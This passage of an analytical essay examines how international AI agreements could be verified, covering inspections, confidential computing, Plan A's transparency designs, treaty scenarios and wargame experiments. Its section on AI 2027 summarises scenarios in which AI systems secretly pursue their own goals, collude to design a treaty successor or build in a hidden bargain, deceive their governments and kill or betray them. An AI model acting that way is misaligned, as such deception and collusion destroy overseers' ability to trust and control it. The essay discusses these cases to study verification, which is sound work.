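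Negotiators have sometimes found a way around the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. American inspectors watched one Soviet factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from such inspections, but both governments thought the evidence was good enough.

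### Whether AI is easier to inspect

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, easy to confuse with civilian work or close to other secrets. AI in general has several of these features. The same model can write advertisements and plan military operations, and governments and companies use AI widely.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, agrees that controlling AI in general would be very difficult but argues that states can manage the trade-off for superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, so a rival could learn a lot without entering them. No economy or army depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors could check its development without examining every use of existing AI. Developers could also keep the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military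 systems. Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to tolerate some loss of secrets because an agreement would be worth so much to them.

Separating military and civilian computers seems the most practical of these points, and governments could begin before signing an agreement. But this protects only secrets kept outside the buildings being inspected. A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are often its training methods, and an inspector may need to see them to understand a training run. Katzke and Futerman also accept that their argument would weaken if developers could train superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power.

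A neutral inspectorate could reduce the exposure by telling governments only whether a party has complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives a government good reason to doubt that it would keep out spies.

Parties could also delay disclosure. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes holding compliance data in escrow until it becomes less sensitive, then releasing it to the monitor. The monitored party will usually prefer a long delay and the monitor a short one. In Gan's main example, a three-month delay would cut the initial response window from 12 months to nine, so monitors would have to work a third harder to deter cheating. Because the window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement would last until roughly month 7 instead of month 18.9.

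### Checking data without seeing it

Privacy-preserving computation can avoid the trade-off more directly. Harack (2026) explains the basic method in *AI Verification*. Two parties agree on a piece of code, one runs it on its private data, and the other receives only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Both sides can examine the code in advance to make sure that it keeps and transmits nothing else, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever is on a screen.

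Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that recent Nvidia chips support, could let an auditor test a model's weights or training data without taking a copy. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used it to demonstrate how organisations can inspect code together and run it on data that each wants to keep from the others. The existing technology may already be good enough for commercial AI.

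Harack doubts that these features would protect state secrets, because their designers didn't build them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. To protect such secrets, Harack proposes a data centre that both sides secure and oversee. The developer would first commit to its data with a code that exposes any later change, as with the network taps described earlier. It would then bring the data to the shared site, where agreed programs would check compliance. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, which is a long time if the response window is already shrinking.

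The monitor also has information to protect. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass without making it safe. The method therefore has to protect both sides' information, and a rule that everyone should publish everything would undermine some of the tests.

A private check can still reveal more than its designers intended. If a monitor may repeatedly ask whether a training run exceeded a limit of its choosing, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to place the run in one of about a thousand size ranges. A rival with those answers could estimate how capable the model is. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, but monitors would find it harder to follow up on anything unexpected.

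### Four designs for transparency in Plan A

Plan A argues that the greater danger is that outsiders will know too little. It requires that the American and Chinese governments be able to see how each other's developers use computing, and it calls for strong protection of model weights. It considers four designs that meet these requirements.

| Design | Who sees the research | New frontier models | Share of algorithms leaked |
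|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything is public | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure area; others get edited reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or communicate freely | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody needs to, because large-scale research stops | No | Not applicable |

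Under total research transparency, companies would still own their data centres, but researchers everywhere could read the code and see experimental results. Anyone could buy computing time at the research sites and test unfinished models. Model weights, some training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay hidden even from the developers' own staff. Separate data centres would run finished models for customers, so most private use of AI would not become public.

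A limit of about one megabyte per second on data leaving the research sites would make it harder to steal weights. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days at the full rate, so the limit would not be enough alone. But a public database would keep a copy of everything that left, so a thief would have to hide the weights among data that anyone could inspect.

Under filtered transparency, edited reports and model weights can leave the secure area, and so can the researchers, who carry ideas in their heads. Algorithmic security keeps those ideas from leaving by holding researchers and auditors on site. Governments and the public then have to rely on those auditors, because too little information comes out for anyone else to oversee the work.

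Plan A recommends total research transparency because it treats poor regulation as a bigger concern than covert projects. Governments will have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and whether a developer's case for safety is sound. If only the developers know the facts, officials have to take advice from the companies they regulate. Publication would let academics, competitors and courts find mistakes, and many more researchers could work on controlling the latest models.

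They also expect publication to weaken the race between companies. If a company could gain an advantage with a model whose reasoning humans can't read, but had to publish the method at once, competitors could copy it, and the company would have given up a useful safety check for little gain. Publication would also make it hard for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model, since outsiders could trace each step of its training.

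The main risk is that covert projects could copy published algorithms. The estimates in the table suggest that this risk differs little between the two more open designs. Moving from total to filtered transparency would still let almost half of the algorithms escape, while algorithmic security would cut the leak by about four fifths. But the paper calls the figures very rough and says that its authors are not security experts. The figures also leave out timing. A covert project would benefit much more from getting an algorithm on the day of its discovery than a year later.

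The paper's main proposal for limiting leaks is to slow the discovery of new algorithms. It estimates that if regulation reduced discoveries by 79%, total transparency would leak about as many algorithms as algorithmic security would without any reduction. Total transparency, the most open design, therefore depends heavily on the rest of the agreement, because publication would help a covert programme far more if developers kept discovering algorithms at full speed.

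Models of racing suggest that publication could also be dangerous because it would bring rivals closer together, and everyone would know it. If the agreement then collapsed, the lead might be 0.05 instead of 0.2. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with hostility at 0.5, this would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 90%. Sharing could also lower hostility, because losing to a rival with similar technology might be less frightening. But hostility would have to fall by the same proportion as the lead, from 0.5 to 0.125, to keep the risk at 60%.

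A smaller lead also leaves less time to respond to a breakout, as in Gan's examples of nearly equal rivals. Total transparency would help monitors notice cheating at declared sites, because many more people could look for it, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared site. So transparency's overall effect on deterrence depends on where a cheat would choose to work.

Publication might also discourage some safety research, because a company that has to publish every result may avoid tests that could show its model behaving badly. Plan A calls this possible result "safety theater" and admits that limited disclosure to auditors would create less of this pressure. Regulators could require the tests, but they would have to know which ones to ask for.

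A researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models, supports total transparency based on experience with more restricted sharing. When METR prepared a public report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the explanations, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once more experts could discuss it, they raised considerations the small group had missed. With total transparency, outsiders could ask open-ended questions from the start and see for themselves whether a company was following a rule.

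The same researcher doubts that governments will adopt the proposal, because it would destroy the value of much of the companies' intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Plan A also predicts opposition from leading developers and much of the US executive branch. The METR researcher thinks a narrower system of outside audits is more likely and could achieve a lot, especially if evaluators worked inside the companies.

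An agreement could start with such a system, sending compliance evidence to the monitor, safety findings to other developers unless the findings contained dangerous details, and algorithms to auditors under strict controls. Governments could then publish more after they had tested the agreement. Restricting access first matters because they can't make a published algorithm secret again. Until they published more, though, officials would be making some of their most important decisions about AI while few independent experts could check the evidence.

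## Written scenarios of agreement and cheating

The transparency designs in Plan A are part of a longer story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down and maintain the agreement until 2040. Anyone writing such a story has to settle details that a formal game can leave open. In Gan's game, monitors can detect breakouts from the first day of a pause because the detection rate is just a number. An author who sets the pause in a particular year has to explain where the monitors got their equipment and which officials let foreigners install it.

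### Testing a plan by writing it out

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described how the nonprofit behind Plan A found a gap in its own plan by writing it out as a scenario. The team wanted the two countries to pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist yet. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier part of the story and changed their current policy priorities.

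Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause catches up in 12 months. So if governments started work on the technology only after signing, a breakout could succeed before the monitors had their equipment.

The team recommends that scenario writers ask at each step what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium". This is close to the equilibrium test in a game, but writers apply it to particular presidents and companies, and must consider that countries that sign an agreement may look for ways out of it. A reader of the post objects that some leaders act on ego or whim. The team accepts that people don't always follow their interests, but wants writers who rely on this to give a reason.

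A story can show when a government has to rely on a rival, a monitor or an AI system, and what the government would know at the time, but not how often that reliance would be justified. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones did, the plan has only a 35% chance of succeeding.

### Two treaties that rely on AI

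*AI 2027*, which the same organisation published in April 2025, forecasts an AI race between the United States and China. The race continues in one ending, and the United States slows down in the other. In both endings, the two countries sign a treaty only after they have built superintelligent AI, and they rely on AI to design and enforce the treaty.

In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs advise their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor that will serve all of humanity. Inspectors from both countries oversee the construction of its hardware, and the old systems shut down as promised. But both AIs had secretly developed their own goals, and they designed the successor to pursue a compromise between those goals. In 2030 the successor releases biological weapons and wipes out humanity.

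In the slowdown ending, the United States has taken the time to build an AI it can trust, while China's AI still has hidden goals. The two countries agree to replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only the treaty's AI, which neither side can change alone. Each government fears back doors in the new chips, so it insists that its own AI help design them. This gives the two AIs a chance to build in a secret bargain. China's AI will receive resources in distant space, and in return it betrays the Chinese government, which later falls in a coup.

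In a model with two governments and a detection probability, the race ending would count as a success, because both governments kept the treaty and the inspectors had no violation to report. The model would leave out the failure because the AIs are not players in it. The inspectors could check the hardware but couldn't tell what the new AI would do, and current tests are worst at establishing claims of that kind.

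### Plan A's deal

In Plan A, the agreement comes before superintelligence exists, so that people can still do the monitoring. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the 90-page scenario in detail. In 2029 the US president proposes cooperation with China, and China accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about job losses, unrest, losing control of AI, and what the United States might do to China if it won the race.

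The first year's measures are crude but easy to check. Large owners and suppliers of chips publish their main purchases and sales, analysts in many countries study the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. About 1% of the computing sold can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because owners retired the chips. Satellite images later show half of this untraced computing in data centres, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing.

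Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep serving customers with existing models, but each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that nobody is training a new one. Most other countries join by the end of the year, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

Research restarts in 2030, with almost all of it public. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they are doing, instead of the Consortium setting up a single global regulator. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that publication makes this possible, because national regulators who can see each other's rules and evidence can negotiate until the rules match. Without publication, a central regulator would have to keep secrets from the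 public or limit itself to coarse rules such as caps on computing.

AI improves until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses again to work on making it trustworthy. In 2040 regulators cautiously allow work towards superintelligence.

During these years, the Consortium slows the development of new algorithms, which covert programmes could copy, but lets computing grow enormously, since inspectors can watch and guard data centres. The extra chips also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. But the chips would also make a new race much faster, so the agreement includes a way to destroy them, called mutually assured compute destruction.

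*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. The chips need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its sites, and each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Each side would then rely on a smaller reserve in "cold storage", divided in roughly the same proportions as computing power before the deal. The sites are close to the rival because more distant ones might lead to a war over the data centres, or tempt both sides to leave them standing.

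In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member wrote that in the branch where China cheats, its covert programme can't easily make up for its lack of computing power with the expert-level AIs that everyone else has, because monitors check what people do with them.

Two other branches have no mutual inspection. In Plan C, China insists on verifying compliance itself, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the negotiations fail. In Plan B, the United States leads a coalition against its rivals and can't satisfy countries that ask how to verify American compliance. The rivalry grows from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. Neither country is a villain in Plan B, since both escalate because they fear the other will get there first.

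### An agency with power to inspect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a legal text and does not narrate events. It proposes a halt with no restart date. It would also create a new international agency, which Plan A avoids doing.

The agency would track AI chips, monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and inspect sites where a member suspected a violation. It would also help enforce a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members would respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack facilities to stop someone from building superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined.

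| | AI 2027, race ending | AI 2027, slowdown ending | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | Inspectors from both countries, then a joint AI | Tamper-evident chips and a joint AI | Each government checks the other, and outsiders read published research | An international agency, with help from national intelligence |
| Whose honesty it relies on | Each government trusts its own AI | Each government trusts its own AI | Neither government trusts the other | Members don't trust each other and can check the agency's findings |
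| What follows a violation | Nobody notices in time | China's government notices too late | Bargaining, then the destruction of new computing | Inspections and sanctions, then sabotage or force |

The draft includes steps between a complaint and an attack. It acknowledges that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it considers that risk smaller than on the current path.

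Plan A has a short companion scenario, Plan S, which describes a similar halt. By the end of 2030 the halt covers 99% of the world's AI computing. Covert projects spring up in many places, but research becomes taboo and progress is at least ten times slower than before. Plan A says that Plan S might be better, and simpler for regulators to carry out. It still favors its own approach on the grounds that even a well-run halt would probably collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done by then. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on how long governments will keep an agreement.

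### What the authors think will happen

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put its chances at between 3% and 15%, citing their own comparison of the plans. 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the broader wording may explain the higher figures. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors says it "probably won't happen". All five consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely path, with a probability of 25% to 50%.

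Hamamoto first reported 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, then corrected this to one author's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts the plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95%, but only if the plan is well executed and lasts ten years. That condition may explain much of the gap, since an attempt could also be badly executed or collapse.

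The team estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. A plan with a 10% chance of starting would therefore have a 5% chance of starting and staying in good condition for a decade.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk from covert projects at around 20%. This is higher than the team's estimate of around 10% mentioned earlier, but it also counts projects that are on track to overtake the deal and so force the other parties to respond. The author considers a covert victory about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown, but a breakdown is two and a half times as likely, which makes it the larger danger overall.

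Better inspections would reduce only part of that larger danger. They may stop a deal from collapsing over false suspicions, but they can't stop a new government from leaving openly. The precedents Astral Codex Ten cites are open exits. The START and New START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

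### No procedure for joint decisions

In 2031, in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model could become dangerous after passing its safety checks. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

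The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would watch and punish each other but not how they would settle a dispute like this. The essay argues that agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to. Governments might refuse to sign if their only option beyond verbal protest was to destroy a growing part of both economies. Any tiebreaker would also favour one side, and neither country would want to be outvoted.

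Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure. Kokotajlo also argued that public research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. This may be true, but it doesn't address the concern that governments won't sign. A milder penalty might help, such as withholding the encrypted messages from a tenth of a rival's chips for a month.

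### Evidence that officials can explain away

In a later comment, the essay's author compares the threat of destroying computing with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, and each side knows that the other can see it. A dangerous advance in AI would give no such signal, so governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog adds that a cheating party would exploit any audit it could influence.

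Officials would also have a strong reason to doubt the evidence, because punishing the rival would hurt their own country. Suppose that destroying the new computing would do a government 50 units of harm, and that ignoring a real breakout would do it 100. It should act only if it thinks a breakout is at least 50% likely. If the economy came to depend so heavily on AI that the destruction would do 80 units of harm, that threshold would rise to 80%.

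In Plan A, the share of work done by AI and robots rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035, so acting against a breakout would become much more damaging. Ignoring one would probably become more damaging too, since a later breakout would be faster, but a minister could dispute that damage much more easily.

Plan A's best answer is that evidence from declared sites would be public. In the 2031 dispute, companies and nonprofits around the world notice the Chinese result, so no government can keep it secret. But evidence about a covert site may come from a few intelligence reports that a government can't publish.

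### Political will by stipulation

Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when that serves them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a well-run American policy could survive Chinese cheating, but it doesn't test whether the United States would cheat, which Chinese leaders would want to know. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that a covert American project could probably divert about as much computing as a Chinese one, but that the team has analysed this less closely.

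Chinese leaders may also see no need for a deal. The essay on Plan A's missing procedures notes that China is perhaps eight months behind in AI models but leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. It argues that Chinese leaders might not expect a defeat, and so would probably not accept such an invasive agreement to avoid one. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken the argument, but replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

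Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that terms attractive to either the United States or China would put off the other. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. In the notation of the earlier games, each country signs only if C is above R, and a concession that raises C for China lowers it for the United States. Verification can't remove that conflict, though a large enough danger from racing could lower R for both countries.

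*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* responds to the objection that the plan will never happen by saying that anyone who believes this should start working on an alternative. The AI Futures Project has since moved partly in that direction. In August it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement. One option was to require the companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, such as 70%, to serving outside customers. This would also slow China, which learns from American models, and American leaders could begin without having to trust the Chinese government.

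### Stockpiled computing

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the growth in computing could make a broken agreement worse than no agreement. It calculates that the world's stock of AI computing will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The Plan A scenario estimates that ten times as much computing makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

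The estimate is sensitive to how much faster research goes with more chips. Under Gan's assumption, a hundredfold increase makes research 10 times as fast instead of 25 times, so the year's research would take about five weeks. A reader commented on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that some experiments take time however many chips a researcher has. If these made up 10% of the year, the burst would still take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. Inspectors would then have more time, but far less than the 12 months at the start of Gan's pause.

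Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy computing would solve the problem. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the cheating side could have copied its new models elsewhere or sent troops to defend its data centres. The other side might also decide not to carry out the threat. If it did, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the cheating side from rebuilding quickly. The cheating side would do the same in return, and together they would destroy most of the physical economy.

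China would have a further reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing and China 20%, but the reserves in cold storage are split 80% to 8%. Carrying out the threat would cut China's computing from more than half of America's to a tenth. An American government that cared mainly about its relative position might even welcome this. A more equal split of the reserves would remove the problem but make it harder to win support for the agreement in Washington.

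Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could automatically bomb the data centres if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also recreate the danger in *AI 2027*, where governments trust AI to enforce a treaty but can't tell what it will do.

Forethought would rather stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Replying to a similar concern, one Plan A author points out that algorithms, unlike computing, spread to covert projects. But the team hasn't ruled the idea out, and another author counts a version that limits computing among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer either, but thinks governments should limit chips first because that is easier to reverse. They could build more data centres later, whereas reversing a build-up would mean destroying data centres and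 factories that their economies already relied on.

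## What people and AI agents do when they play these games

Plan A stipulates that the United States and China sign a deal. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, people play the governments and companies, and they usually end up racing. The game typically has four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

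### Four teams in a race

The game's designers published an analysis in 2024, based on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. According to Axios, they found that a race generally develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. A government misled this way could unknowingly break an agreement. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying its AI.

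Players also negotiated international agreements in many games, but often had trouble making them last. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. The facilitators' experience shows that these patterns recur, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often players cooperate. Even if a careful count had found a lasting agreement in half of the 43 games, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

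The rules probably produce some of these results. The designers built the game to simulate a race, so each team starts with rivals and a prize. Facilitators also decide what happens when nobody cooperates, and if they expect a disaster, good endings will tend to follow cooperation. The companies' habit of misleading governments is more informative, because players could have chosen to be honest. The games don't show whether inspections would have made the agreements last, because nobody ran the same game with reliable inspections for some groups and none for others.

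Two tabletop games from the AI Futures Project show how much the outcome can depend on which government is worried about AI and competent. In one, the US government was more worried and more competent than the designers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence, and little to offer a US government that was ahead and unwilling to stop.

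These were single games, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. In both, the briefing specified which government wanted a pause. The games are therefore better evidence about whether a government that wants a pause could get an agreement than about whether any government would want one.

### Officials facing a Chinese moonshot

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which 10 to 16 people consider how the US government should respond to a sudden AI crisis. The participants, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours and usually play senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Over two turns, they discuss what the crisis means and recommend a response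 to the president.

Two Moonshots is the exercise that bears most directly on cooperation with a rival. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs, which would mean 60 to 96 players if each run had the usual 10 to 16. In the first turn, players learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

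The players disagreed about whether to cooperate with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

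These disagreements resemble the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. The players all had the same briefing, but they seem to have disagreed about whether T ranks above C. RAND's mathematical model of the race depends on the same judgment. A government whose advisers disagree in this way might not have a single set of payoffs for a rival to estimate.

The players in Two Moonshots had to judge claims about capability, namely whether China could really reach AGI in a year and whether the US company had already done so. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, lists "credible technical verification" among the needs that emerged. But an inspector checking a treaty would need to know whether a developer had kept to its limits. Two Moonshots did not test that, because there was no agreement in either turn and the format has no Chinese team that could accept an offer,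 reject it or cheat.

In four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, which later turned out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A monitor that detected a violation but couldn't identify who had ordered it might leave governments with the same uncertainty about how to respond.

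The series has grown well beyond these ten runs. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later scenario about an AI-generated virus, which involved 119 people in ten exercises. More runs of the same format would show more reliably what Americans recommend, but not how a rival would respond.

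### Safe or unsafe, one round at a time

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with 471 recruits. It analyses the decisions of 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

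If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

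The expected points below are calculated from the rules, assuming each player chooses once for a whole nine-round race. They appear alongside how often participants actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (C) | Only this player unsafe (T) | Both unsafe (R) | Only the rival unsafe (S) | Trust needed | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | No level is enough | 64% |
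| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0.03 | 56% |

When the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, the trust that restraint requires falls from about two thirds to almost nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make people choose Unsafe less often, but people chose it about as often under both maximums, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Behaviour under the 10% maximum differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The risk may not explain all of that difference, because the researchers added the 10% version later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% maximum.

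The response may have been weak partly because players could cheat just a little. Under the 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who makes that one choice wins the whole prize and gets about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. The rival can draw level with an Unsafe choice of its own, but only if there is another round, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last.

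Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65% to 70% of the time. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker than the evidence that they copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, after a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect was barely significant. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers chose the analyses behind both findings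 after seeing that their main predictions had failed.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which measured how willing they were to take risks with money. The choice didn't predict how they played. A model that gave each company a fixed willingness to take risks would therefore have missed much of what mattered here, although small gambles may measure this poorly. A better model might let each player respond to the rival's last move, so that one violation could lead a party that would otherwise have complied to cheat as well.

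The experiment also shows that detection alone may not be enough to deter unsafe choices. After every round, both players saw what the other had done, yet more than half of the choices were Unsafe. The players had no agreement to break and faced no penalty except the rival's next move. The stakes were small, with bonuses of at most £5, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. A real AI catastrophe could harm everyone, which might make people more careful or more afraid of what a reckless rival would do.

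### Language models as developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models instead of people play the users, developers and regulators in the game from Alalawi and colleagues. Every agent in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

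The researchers compared two kinds of trust. Under full trust, a user who adopts AI does so whatever the regulator's record, while under conditional trust the user adopts it only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. As in the original model, a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding of 4, and enforcement costs either 0.5 or 5.

In games played once, the two models often gave different results.

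| Trust | Cost of enforcing | What a regulator gains by enforcing on a compliant developer | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | −0.5 | Users mostly refuse AI, except in some games where even unsafe AI benefits them | Much the same |
| Full | 5 | −5 | Users mostly refuse AI | Users adopt, developers comply and regulators enforce |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 3.5 | Users adopt, developers comply and regulators enforce | Users refuse, developers are unsafe and regulators are idle |
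| Conditional | 5 | −1 | Mostly adoption and compliance, with some lapses | Users refuse, developers are unsafe and regulators are idle |

Conditional trust helped with GPT-4o and did harm with Mistral Large. Both results are equilibria when enforcement is cheap. If the others cooperate, each agent does best to cooperate too, but if users refuse AI, a developer or regulator that cooperates only loses money. The result depends on what the agents expect of each other, as in a trust dilemma.

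But payoffs don't fully explain the agents' behavior. Under full trust with expensive enforcement, regulators running on Mistral Large enforced the rules even though each could have raised its payoff by 5 by stopping. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with patterns from their training data, such as public opinion about regulators. This would be hard to test without knowing what was in the data.

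The results changed again when the same three agents played ten rounds. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. In games with conditional trust and cheap enforcement, the researchers also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator. With both models, most of these games ended with users refusing AI and neither developers nor regulators cooperating. Adding a sentence to the instructions could therefore undo the good result GPT-4o had produced with the same payoffs.

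### Which players resemble governments

RAND's players are probably the closest to the people who would advise a president, and a two-hour discussion can raise considerations that payoff tables leave out. But they represent one side, and each gets only a couple of chances to respond. The online participants made thousands of decisions against real opponents, which makes their behaviour easier to measure, but they had no colleagues, voters or intelligence agencies. They also had only two minutes per round, whereas a government may take months to decide whether a rival has cheated.

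Companies may resemble the participants in the online experiment somewhat more than governments do. A small group of executives can change a company's plans quickly, and they watch their competitors' releases closely. But they also answer to lawyers and investors, and have much more than £5 at stake. People also departed from the predicted equilibrium in earlier laboratory inspection games, so neither the online experiment nor the laboratory evidence supports assuming that real players calculate perfectly.

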